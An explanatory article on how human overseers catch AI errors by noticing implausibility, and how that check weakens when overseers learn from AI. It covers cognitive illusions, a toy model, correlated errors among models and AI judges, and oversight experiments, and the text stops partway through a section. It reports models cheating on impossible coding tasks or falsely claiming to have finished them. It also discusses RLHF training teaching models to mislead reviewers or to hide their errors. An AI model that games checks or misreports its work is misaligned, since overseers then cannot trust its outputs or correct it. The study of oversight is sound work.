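# Catching AI errors by implausibility when overseers' background knowledge comes from AI

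## How people notice that something is implausible

People who supervise artificial intelligence (AI) systems often catch a mistake because the output clashes with something they already know. Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks an AI system to draft a leaflet for a patient who is starting methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis, and the draft tells the patient to take the tablets every day. The grammar is fine and the rest of the leaflet is accurate. The pharmacist notices the error because patients with this disease take methotrexate once a week, and daily doses have killed people, but someone who didn't know this would probably have approved the leaflet.

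The pharmacist in this example is an *overseer*, a person who must decide whether to accept, correct or reject an AI system's output. The pharmacist did an *implausibility check*, which means judging an output suspect because it conflicts with what one already believes, without looking anything up. *Verification* means testing the output against something outside the overseer's head, such as a source, a measurement, a calculation or a test run. For example, the pharmacist could verify the dose by looking it up in a drug reference.

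An implausibility check takes about a second and requires no work beyond reading. It therefore covers everything the overseer reads with understanding, but it can only catch errors on matters where the overseer already holds some belief. Verification can also expose errors on points where the overseer had no opinion, but it can take minutes or weeks, so overseers usually limit it to a sample or to the claims that matter most. They often choose what to verify because something seemed wrong as they read, as when a pharmacist doubts a claim and checks a reference book, so an error that raises no doubt may escape both checks.

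### Counting catches and false alarms

To measure how well a check works, researchers need outputs whose correctness they know in advance. Many use *planted errors*, mistakes they put into an output on purpose so that they can count catches and misses. Each judgement then has one of four outcomes.

| | Overseer flags or changes the output | Overseer accepts the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is wrong** | Catch | Miss |
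| **Output is correct** | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

The *catch rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer flags or corrects. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct outputs that the overseer flags or changes. Either rate can look excellent for an overseer who exercises no judgement, since rejecting every output gives a perfect catch rate and accepting every output gives a false-alarm rate of zero.

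The AI's error rate also affects what share of an overseer's flags are correct. If 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, an overseer who flags 70% of wrong outputs and 10% of correct ones will flag 35 errors and 95 correct outputs, so nearly three in four flags are mistaken. If the AI improves until only 10 in 1,000 outputs are wrong, the same overseer will flag 7 errors and 99 correct outputs.

The catch rate (the share of false claims rejected) and the false-alarm rate (the share of true claims rejected) tend to move together. In an experiment from *More than true or false*, participants judged true and false claims about scientific issues of public interest. Some claims fitted their prior beliefs and others clashed with them. Participants rejected 71% of the false claims that clashed and 40% of those that fitted, but they also rejected 41% of the true claims that clashed and 14% of those that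 fitted. A standard measure of how well people tell two things apart is d′, the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate after converting each to standard-deviation units. It comes to about 0.8 for both the clashing and the fitting claims, so a clash made participants more likely to reject a claim but no better at telling true from false. This is partly because the experiment crossed belief with accuracy, so many true claims clashed too. An implausibility check works better when the checker's beliefs are more accurate, and a pharmacist's beliefs about doses are far more accurate than the beliefs tested here.

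### Epistemic vigilance

What we know about how people notice implausible claims comes mostly from research on how they treat what other people tell them. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) proposed in *Epistemic Vigilance* that humans have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation. Some assess the speaker's competence and honesty, and others assess the content of the message. An implausibility check belongs to the second group.

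People can't compare a new claim with everything they know, but Sperber and colleagues argue that they don't need to, because understanding a sentence already brings a few related beliefs to mind. The listener draws inferences from the sentence and those beliefs together, and may find a contradiction. In one of their examples, a listener who thinks Gil is a doctor hears from Lucy that Gil is only 22. The listener also believes that medical training takes many years, so they have to reject at least one of these three claims.

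When a claim conflicts with something a listener believes, the listener's response depends on how much they trust the source and how firmly they hold the belief. A listener who distrusts the source rejects the claim. If the source seems authoritative and the belief is weak, the listener corrects the belief. A listener who is confident of both has to become less sure of at least one, and usually needs to think consciously about which.

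An overseer who notices that an AI's claim conflicts with their own correct belief may still give up that belief if they trust the AI enough. A related tendency is *automation bias*, which is accepting an automated system's output and giving too little weight to contrary evidence. Experiments with AI advice have found that this can happen even when the contrary evidence is in plain view.

The theory that Sperber and colleagues outlined has a rival. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert held that people accept a statement as they understand it and can reject it only afterwards, with effort. In a typical experiment, his group showed participants invented facts about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the signal TRUE or FALSE. Participants distracted during the signal later tended to remember false statements as true. Defenders of the vigilance theory reply that participants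 could infer nothing from learning that a Monishna is not a star. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) used statements that would be informative to the reader if false, automatic acceptance disappeared. If that is right, vigilance should vary with how much an output matters to the person reading it, and overseers may give little to a routine item late in a long queue.

### The Moses illusion

In 1981 the psychologists Erickson and Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Most said two. In the biblical story Noah builds the Ark, and a later question confirmed that the participants knew this. The experimenters had even warned them that some questions would contain errors, and had given an example.

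The experiment used four such questions, and participants answered them as though nothing were wrong 52% of the time, according to a results table in Büttner's doctoral thesis, *Moses and the Ark* (2002). For the Moses question alone, the figure was 80%, the psychologist Lisa Fazio reports in The Conversation. When Erickson and Mattson turned the questions into statements for participants to mark true or false, the rate fell to 26.5%. Büttner also found more illusions with questions than with statements. People seem to miss more errors when they are trying to get an answer out of a sentence than when they are only judging it, and overseers who want to use an AI's output are often doing both.

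Several obvious explanations fail. Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996), in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, review earlier experiments by Reder and Kusbit that tested them:

- Politeness. If participants noticed the slip and tactfully ignored it, reporting it should have been easier than answering the gist of the question. It was harder.
- Careless reading. Participants spent, if anything, longer on the wrong word when they missed the error than when they caught it.
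- Poor recall. Studying the relevant facts beforehand made participants faster and more accurate at answering, yet they missed the planted errors almost as often (31% against 35%, in Büttner's table).

The remaining explanation is partial matching. Readers compare a sentence with memory only closely enough to get on with the task, and accept a word that shares enough features with the correct one. They accept Moses in place of Noah in a question about the Ark because both are Old Testament figures, but when the question names Nixon, they don't try to answer it.

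Kamas and colleagues then tested an apparent remedy by measuring false alarms as well as catches. Their participants studied facts with either the key word in capitals ("NOAH took two animals") or the answer in capitals ("TWO"). Those who had seen the key word in capitals later caught 75% of the faulty questions, against 63% for the others. But they also answered fewer of the sound questions correctly, 90% against 94%, because they had begun to reject some of those too. A measure of sensitivity that combines both rates showed no significant difference. Another experiment in the series did somewhat better, with a preliminary question that brought out how the right term differs from the wrong one. Participants then detected 59% of the faulty questions, against 47% after an irrelevant question.

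Hard-to-read print involves a similar trade-off: it can help people notice a faulty question, but it can also make them answer a sound one incorrectly. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, gave 32 students the Moses question in either a clear or an awkward font. With the clear font, 15 of 17 missed the error and answered "two", compared with 8 of 15 with the awkward font. But on a sound question about Switzerland, 15 of 17 answered correctly with the clear font and only 8 of 15 with the awkward one. A second experiment with 60 students found the benefit again, but the harm was too small to be statistically significant. These samples are small, and a related finding, that hard-to-read print improves logical reasoning, did not hold up in a replication attempt. The original study found an effect of 0.64 standard deviations and the replication found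 −0.03, according to *Overcoming intuition*, an entry in FORRT's replication atlas.

### Readers who absorb what they know to be false

Readers who miss an error can also repeat it later. Fazio, Barber and colleagues (2013), in *Creating illusions of knowledge*, tested participants' general knowledge and two weeks later gave them stories containing errors, such as the claim that Franklin invented the light bulb. On a later test, participants repeated errors from the stories, even on questions they had answered correctly and with the highest confidence before reading. The effect was as large for facts they had known as for facts they had not. Psychologists call this failure to use relevant knowledge *knowledge neglect*.

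Readers of fiction expect authors to make things up, and nobody had asked these readers to judge the text, so the result may exaggerate what happens to an overseer at work. Other experiments come closer to an overseer's situation. In *Learning errors from fiction*, Marsh and Fazio (2006) found that warning students that the stories contained errors did not help, and neither did making the prose easier, which should have left readers more attention for checking. Having them press a key whenever they noticed an error reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. According to Fazio's overview, people repeated more of a story's errors when a recording of it was slowed down or when the critical information was printed in red.

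The overview also reports that even readers who had to judge every sentence as they went caught only about 30% of the errors, although their prior knowledge should have let them catch at least 70%. The measures that did help all made readers take a position as they read. Researchers have tried a similar remedy with AI tools, called *cognitive forcing*, in which overseers must commit to their own answer before they see the AI's.

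Expertise also helps, but only to a degree. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, gave graduate students in biology and history faulty questions from both fields, such as in which US state the forty-niners were searching for oil (they were searching for gold). The students missed fewer errors in their own field and were less likely to repeat them later, but they still missed some, even when the wrong word was bolded and underlined.

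### Errors that look odd and errors that look right

Partial matching suggests why some errors are much easier to catch than others. An error looks odd when the wrong element has little in common with what the reader expects there, as with Nixon on the Ark, and looks right when it has a lot in common with the correct one. This also depends on the reader. The phrase "every day" looked obviously wrong to the pharmacist but would look normal to most people.

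Language models are prone to errors that look right. They generate text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next, based on an enormous body of human writing. A wrong prediction still tends to be the right type of thing, such as a plausible author for an article that does not exist or a dose in the correct units. These errors are like the substitution in the Moses illusion. Human writers who don't understand their subject often reveal it through clumsy wording or misused terms, but a model's wrong paragraphs can read just like its right ones.

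Ease of reading also encourages belief. Song and Schwarz cite experiments in which people were more likely to judge a statement true when the colours made it easy to read, or when it rhymed. People also tend to rate statements they have met before as truer. *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* reports that this happens even when people know better, and that participants sometimes went by how easily a statement read instead of using what they knew.

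Readers are also less likely to notice an error in a subordinate clause, where a writer usually puts what the reader may take for granted. In an experiment by Baker and Wagner that Büttner reviews, readers looked for false information in short explanatory paragraphs and found 80% of the errors in main clauses and 69% of those in subordinate clauses. One sentence from that research is about the purpose of bloodletting and mentions only in passing that it was done "with the aid of rats" instead of leeches.

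An overseer cannot safely infer that the easy parts of an AI's output are sound because the hard parts are, though that would be a fair inference about a human expert's work. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* that the leading systems of early 2026 could answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science but still struggled with some simpler tasks, such as recovering from basic errors in longer pieces of work.

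### Where the overseer's knowledge comes from

The participants in the experiments on Noah and the light bulb had learned the facts from sources other than the texts they were reading. They had *independent knowledge*, meaning beliefs that an overseer did not get, directly or indirectly, from the AI under review or from one with similar errors. *AI-derived knowledge* means beliefs the overseer got from AI outputs, including AI-written articles, summaries and reference works.

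An overseer may accept a wrong output because they failed to use what they know or because they lack independent knowledge, and the two causes are easy to confuse. Someone who knows that Noah built the Ark and still answers "two" has failed to use that knowledge. Someone who learned from an AI system that Moses built it has no belief that conflicts with the question. The Moses experiments tested participants' knowledge separately because catch rates alone don't distinguish these cases. A reminder to read carefully may help the first person, but it won't help the second.

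A *shared error* is a mistake that an AI and its overseer both make on the same item. An overseer who learned the subject from that AI may have learned some of its mistakes too. The story experiments show how this could happen without anyone noticing. Readers took in an error from one text and later repeated it as their own knowledge, and they would presumably have relied on it when judging the next text.

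The problem is relevant to *scalable oversight*, the search for methods that let people judge AI systems more knowledgeable or capable than themselves. In one such method, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person decides which is right. The person decides partly by what seems plausible to them, and their sense of what is plausible may come in large part from AI.

The pharmacist learned about weekly methotrexate from lecturers, textbooks and patients' charts. What happens to this check when the overseer learned such facts from the same system that wrote the leaflet?

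## What theory says when the check and the output share a source

A toy model gives a rough answer. Its numbers are illustrations, not data.

Suppose an overseer has a relevant belief about a share *k* of an AI's outputs. The overseer flags outputs that conflict with these beliefs and accepts all others. A share *s* of the beliefs came from the same AI, and the rest are independent.

When an output is wrong, an AI-derived belief repeats the error with chance *c*, and then the overseer notices no conflict. Independent beliefs are wrong with chance *b*, but the toy model assumes that they never contain the same error as the AI, so they always conflict with a wrong output. This gives

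catch rate = *k*[(1 − *s*) + *s*(1 − *c*)] = *k*(1 − *sc*).

When an output is correct, AI-derived beliefs always agree with it. Only a wrong independent belief can cause a false alarm, so

false-alarm rate = *kb*(1 − *s*).

Now let the AI be wrong on 10% of outputs, with *k* = 0.6, *c* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.1.

| Share of beliefs from the AI (*s*) | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Outputs on which the overseer agrees with the AI | Errors among accepted outputs |
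|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 6% | 88.6% | 4.5% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 3% | 93.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.9 | 17% | 0.6% | 97.8% | 8.5% |

The AI is equally accurate in all three rows, but almost everything the overseer can see improves from top to bottom. They disagree with the AI less often, raise fewer false alarms, and are right more often when they flag an output (53% of the time in the top row and 76% in the bottom one). Only the catch rate and the last column get worse, and calculating either requires knowing which outputs were wrong. With no check at all, 10% of accepted outputs would be wrong, so the overseer in the bottom row achieves very little.

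The decline comes entirely from lost independence, because this overseer uses every belief they hold. Real overseers use only some of theirs, so their catch rates would be lower in every row.

### Substitution and addition

The table describes *substitution*, in which each AI-derived belief replaces an independent one and *k* stays the same. A trainee pharmacist who asks an AI system about each drug instead of opening a textbook is substituting.

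In the *addition* case, the overseer keeps every independent belief and also learns things from the AI that they would not otherwise have known. Suppose this raises *k* from 0.6 to 0.9. A third of the overseer's beliefs are then AI-derived, the catch rate rises to 66%, and the false-alarm rate stays at 6%. The gain is small because the added beliefs expose only one in five of the errors they cover. But the overseer previously had no beliefs about those outputs, so even a poor check is an improvement.

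Most people who learn from AI probably do some of both. At *c* = 0.8, an overseer needs five new AI-derived beliefs to make up for each independent belief they lose, and they can run out of outputs to form new beliefs about. An overseer with beliefs about every output, half of them independent, catches 60% of errors (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), the same as the overseer in the top row of the table. If independent beliefs cover less than half of the outputs, learning more from the AI cannot bring the catch rate back to 60%.

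Whether someone is adding or substituting depends on what they would have done without the AI, which is hard to observe. An engineer who uses AI to read up on tax law would probably never have studied it otherwise, while a law student would have learned the same rules from a lecturer. Even the overseer may not know, because a textbook or encyclopedia article that looks independent may contain AI-written text.

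The toy model also overstates how often people with independent beliefs would catch AI errors. Language models learn from human writing, so a person who has never used AI can still share a popular misconception with a model. Experiments on scalable oversight have measured how far human and model errors overlap. Any such overlap would lower the catch rate most in the top row and narrow the gap between the rows.

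### When an AI-derived belief repeats the error

The damage from substitution depends heavily on *c*. At *c* = 0, an overseer who learned everything from the AI would still catch 60% of its errors.

Random errors make *c* small. Suppose an AI system gives the correct dose of a drug nine times in ten and some varying wrong dose the rest of the time. An overseer who asked it last month probably got the correct dose, and will notice when today's output differs. The chance that last month's answer contained the same error is below 10%. (An overseer who was unlucky last month now believes a wrong dose and will reject correct ones, so random errors also cause false alarms that the toy model leaves out.)

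When an error is systematic, the AI gives the same wrong dose every time, so *c* is close to 1 and asking the AI again doesn't help. An implausibility check that relies on AI-derived knowledge therefore works better on an erratic AI than on a consistent one with the same error rate.

Replacing the AI with a new version also changes *c*. Overseers who learned from the old version can catch errors that only the new one makes. They may also flag correct output where the new version has fixed an error they still believe.

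For example, suppose the overseer in the bottom row of the table now checks a successor AI that has corrected half of the old AI's errors and made no new ones. Of 1,000 outputs, 50 are still wrong and 50 are newly correct. The overseer has AI-derived beliefs about 27 of the newly correct ones. If four in five of those beliefs still contain the old error, they cause about 22 false alarms, and wrong independent beliefs cause another 5 or 6. The overseer catches about 8 of the remaining errors. With the old AI, the same overseer would have caught 17 errors and raised 5 false alarms.

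### Asking a second AI model

An overseer could learn from one company's AI and check the output of another's, or ask a second AI model about the first one's output. Either approach would help a great deal if the two models made different mistakes.

For two models, *c* is the chance that the second is wrong when the first is, multiplied by the chance that their wrong answers match. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often wrong answers match, using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Among 71 models on Helm, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. Among 349 models on HuggingFace's leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected from random choice.

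When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture. More accurate models also matched more often, even after the researchers controlled for those similarities. In one case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly described any connection between them.

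Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction matters because accurate models often agree even when their mistakes are unrelated. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. The measure divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. The researchers sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same band. In the more accurate bands, the models' mistakes were more alike.

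The researchers also had nine models judge other models' answers without access to the solutions. All nine favoured models similar to themselves, even with accuracy controlled for. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

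Goel and colleagues also trained larger models on the answers of smaller ones, and the larger models improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. Similarly, an overseer who adds a new source benefits from whatever it gets right that they did not already know.

The models in these two papers are now old, but newer ones also share errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine AI judges 1,000 items to classify. If their errors had been independent, all nine should have been wrong together on fewer than one item. They were all wrong on 51. A standard formula converts the average correlation between the judges' errors, 0.391, into a number of independent votes:

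9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

Some of those 51 items may have doubtful official labels, which would make the judges' errors look more similar than they are. But doubtful labels are unlikely to explain why the judges wrongly chose the category "contradiction" so often.

### Less correlation, almost as many shared errors

A common suggestion is to pair models from different families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested it on 15 open-weight models from five families. They measured *false agreement*, the share of false claims that both models accept. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

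false agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. Suppose, as a made-up example, that two models each accept 20% of false claims and that ρ is 0.36. Chance contributes 4 percentage points and correlation 5.8, so both models accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while halving one model's error rate instead reduces it to 6.3%.

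Measurements gave a similar result. Gorbett and colleagues read the models' verdicts with *probes*, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a model's family is a poor predictor of how useful it will be as a check.

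Accuracy made more difference. Probes produced less false agreement than the models' own yes-or-no answers (9.1% against 13.3% in one comparison). Almost all of the improvement came from the chance term, and the probes' errors were at least as correlated as the errors in the answers.

On average, disagreement between two probes left about 60% of the more accurate one's errors hidden, which suggests that *c* is about 0.6 when an overseer's AI-derived beliefs come from a different model. In the bottom row of the table, this would raise the catch rate from 17% to 28%, still less than half the rate with independent beliefs. The estimate is rough. Any two errors on a true-or-false claim match, whereas two wrong doses might differ, so *c* could be lower for open-ended outputs. It could also be higher, because Gorbett and colleagues, who tested models on fixed claims, suggest that errors may be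 more correlated when one model judges another's own text.

Two models that agree on an error sometimes contradict themselves, and an overseer can detect this without knowing the answer. If both accept that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and also that it is larger, both must have made a mistake. But if both accept only that it is larger, their answers look the same as agreement on the truth. On three of the datasets, 8–37% of what pairs of models jointly accepted was false, and contradictions could prove an error in only 2–11%. The same limit applies to an overseer who has learned a consistent but false account of a subject.

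Adding a different kind of check can help much more than adding another model. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted 416 errors in logs of AI agents working with simulated health records and asked six AI judges to find them. The score was the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. The best single judge scored 0.81, and all six together scored only about 0.85 because their errors largely overlapped.

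A majority of the judges caught 87% of the planted errors. A simple rule-based program that compared the agents' actions with the health record caught 71%, and the program and the judges together caught 97%. The judges caught all the wrong medical codes, which the program missed entirely. The program did better on misreported clinical values, catching 70% to the judges' 35%. The correct records in the experiment had all passed the program beforehand, so the result does not show how many false alarms the program would raise in use.

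### Programs that fail together

Software engineers faced a similar problem decades before language models. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. A computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. If the versions fail independently, two of them will almost never fail on the same input.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before entering the experiment, and then ran on a million more. Six versions never failed, and all but four were correct on more than 99.9% of the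 tests.

Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, whereas independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases. Eight programs failed at once on two of the cases. Different backgrounds did not prevent this, since every shared fault the researchers identified occurred at both universities.

The shared faults were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in mathematics but not on a computer with limited precision. Others forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees. The programmers worked independently but made the same mistakes because they had met the same difficulties in the problem.

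Some proponents of N-version programming disputed the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their critics had made inaccurate statements about it. The original paper claimed less than some readers assumed. It rejected independence for one small program and left open whether voting could still be worthwhile.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. The models came from several companies and wrote in three programming languages, and 48 of their programs passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the faulty programs contained the same geometric mistake. The specification asked about the smallest circle enclosing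 three points, but the agents calculated the circle passing through all three, which is sometimes larger.

Voting cut the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. More than half of the single-program average came from one program that failed 10,469 times, and two correct programs can outvote it. But voting can't remove a mistake that most of the voters share, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times.

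Knight and Leveson also found that about half of the faults occurred in more than one program, a surprisingly high share. They suggested that ordinary testing might be part of the reason, because a compiler or a test may catch one programmer's odd slip but miss a misconception that many people share. The faults left after checking would then be more alike than the faults the programmers originally made, which matters for human overseers.

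### Training on reviewers' approval

A similar selection may happen when developers train AI on human judgements. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. Often a second model, the reward model, learns to predict people's ratings and then supplies most of the ratings used in training.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that such training leaves the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. The authors work at the UK's AI Security Institute, and their subject is the plan to have AI agents do alignment research, which aims to ensure that AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Their argument assumes that the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. It goes roughly as follows:

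1. Some research tasks have no clear test of success, and human judgement about them is systematically flawed. Deciding how much an experiment on a weak model reveals about a stronger one is such a task.
2. On these tasks, training on human feedback rewards outputs that look correct to reviewers, whether or not they are correct.
3. Training therefore removes errors that reviewers notice, and the remaining errors are mostly ones that they do not.
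4. Further review by people with the same weaknesses will miss those errors too.

Most fields eventually correct such mistakes, because later experiments fail or products break. Bowkis and colleagues say that alignment research cannot rely on this, since the first sign that a safety assessment was wrong might be the release of a dangerous system.

They give other reasons to expect hidden errors. An AI agent may make mistakes that no human would make and that reviewers therefore don't look for, such as giving a file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents built from the same model may also produce ten papers that look like ten pieces of evidence but all rest on one mistaken assumption.

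The argument does not depend on where overseers got their knowledge. The overseer in the top row of the table, whose beliefs are all independent, catches 60 of the 100 errors in 1,000 outputs and misses 40. If training eliminates nine in ten of the errors this overseer can catch, 46 errors remain and the overseer catches 6 of them, so the catch rate falls from 60% to 13%.

The overseer still accepts 40 errors, the same number as before, and the AI has become more accurate. The main danger at this stage is that an overseer who rarely finds an error may conclude that few exist, check less, or trust the AI with more important work.

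Training that turned visible errors into hidden ones would be much worse. The 60 errors that the overseer used to catch would still be there, in more convincing form, and accepted errors could rise from 40 towards 100. The outcome therefore depends on whether a model that receives low ratings for a visible mistake learns to get the answer right or to make the mistake less visible.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to reading-comprehension questions and programming problems. After RLHF, the model was better at convincing people that it was right, but it was not right more often.

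Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code behind that result, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). In the reading task, the reward model received the question, the possible answers and the trained model's argument, but not the story itself, so it could not reward correctness. The trained model received a version of the story so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable from it. Training could therefore improve little besides the persuasiveness of the model's arguments.

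They then repeated one of the reading experiments with a newer model and gave both models the full story. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but removed the full stories, accuracy barely rose above chance.

The best reply to the approval argument is that if the person or model giving the reward has access to the facts, being correct is often the easiest way to earn approval, and training on approval then removes errors of all kinds. However, Chandna and colleagues tested only one setting and did not repeat the trial with human judges. They also accept that training on human feedback creates some incentive to mislead, and doubt only that Wen and colleagues measured its size.

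The reply also doesn't cover the tasks that Bowkis and colleagues worry about most. Giving the reward model the story made the reading task easy to judge, but for some research questions nobody has the equivalent of the story. Evidence from present systems only weakly supports either side. Bowkis and colleagues report that models released in spring 2026 often cheated on impossible coding tasks or falsely reported finishing them, and that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. If approval training had already hidden most errors, we would expect to see fewer blatant ones. But developers also train models on automatic tests, which probably cause some of this cheating.

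The approval argument becomes stronger when reviewers learn from the AI they are rating. In the bottom row of the table, nine-tenths of the reviewer's beliefs come from the AI, and the reviewer approves 83 of every 100 errors. Training on those ratings could correct at most the other 17 and would reward the AI for repeating the 83 that were approved.

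## Experiments with people who could have known better

Overseers use only some of what they know. Researchers can measure this shortfall by planting errors that participants have the knowledge or evidence to catch. Experiments on scalable oversight instead involve overseers who lack the knowledge.

### Scans with wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into BI-RADS categories, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

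| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly after a wrong suggestion | Rated wrongly after a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 19.8% | 20.3% |
| Moderate | 24.8% | 18.7% |
| Most | 45.5% | 17.7% |

The last column is a false-alarm rate, because anyone who rated an image wrongly after a correct suggestion must have rejected that suggestion. The middle column gives a minimum catch rate, because a radiologist who rejected a wrong category but chose another wrong one still counts as a failure. The least experienced group corrected about a fifth of the wrong suggestions and rejected about a fifth of the correct ones.

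Every radiologist saw a suggestion for every image, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have rated the 12 images without one. Some of those images may simply have been hard.

A later experiment tracked radiologists' eyes. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that their median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI gave a false-negative suggestion. The radiologists also looked at those images less closely, with fewer and shorter fixations. They may therefore miss some cancers before they can judge whether the AI's suggestion is plausible, because they can't find a shadow suspicious without looking at it.

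These results concern what people do when the AI is wrong, which is only part of its effect in a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial of breast screening with about 106,000 Swedish women. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% with the standard reading by two radiologists, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Radiologists who are poor at catching an AI's errors can still do better with it if it errs rarely enough and helps often enough.

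### An AI system that gets worse

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors notice when a reliable system breaks down. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced physicians. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI recommendation. The instructions described the AI as 96% accurate in validation.

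The researchers had in fact set the recommendations by hand. The recommendations were right for nine of the ten recordings in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the fourth. In the fourth block, the sound wave on the screen also came from a different recording than the sound in the headphones, which was another sign that something was wrong.

Half of the participants saw the recommendation before they listened. The other half, who were assigned to cognitive forcing, classified the recording and rated their confidence before they saw the recommendation, and could then change their answer.

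Accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants caught 58% of the errors in that block, while random guessing would have caught 50%.

Participants also rejected good advice. If they had accepted every recommendation in the first block, they would have been 90% accurate, nine points more than they achieved. They must have rejected between 10% and 21% of the correct recommendations in that block, depending on how many participants caught the one wrong recommendation.

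Cognitive forcing showed no benefit. In the last block, participants who had committed to an answer first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. With 24 people in each group and ten recordings in the block, this is weak evidence that forcing does harm.

The forcing group's unaided first answers were about as accurate in the last block as in the first, so these participants could still tell normal from abnormal. But from the second block on, their final answers were less accurate than their first ones, which means some participants entered the right answer and then changed it.

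Few participants realised that the AI had deteriorated. Afterwards, six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned it without prompting, and 18 (37.5%) did when asked directly whether the system had changed. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. In the forcing group, confidence in the first answers also fell, although those answers were no worse. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to doubt their own judgement when they should have doubted the AI.

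A sensible person might do this because deferring to the AI looks reasonable in each case. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time alone, believes that the AI is right 96% of the time, and assumes that their mistakes are unrelated. On these assumptions, when the two disagree about a heart sound, the AI is six times as likely to be right (0.96 × 0.20 against 0.04 × 0.80). But the physician should also expect to disagree with such an AI on only about 22% of recordings, and would disagree with an AI that is always wrong on 80%. A physician who judges each output separately can miss this difference, but would notice it within ten or twenty recordings by keeping a tally.

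Participants classified recordings without a patient to examine or a chart to read, and nearly half had no professional experience. The AI's performance also declined faster and further than most real systems' would. Because the blocks always came in the same order, the researchers could not separate the effect of the AI's errors from the effects of fatigue or the mismatched pictures at the end.

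### Errors with the evidence in plain view

The heart-sound task required a trained ear. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, used an error that anyone could correct by counting. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with five answers, each already marked right or wrong, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. In the harsh version, four answers were right, so the fair grade was 8. In the lenient version, one was right, so the fair grade was 2. A label attributed the proposed grade to either a colleague or an AI grading system, and the teachers entered the grade they thought the work deserved.

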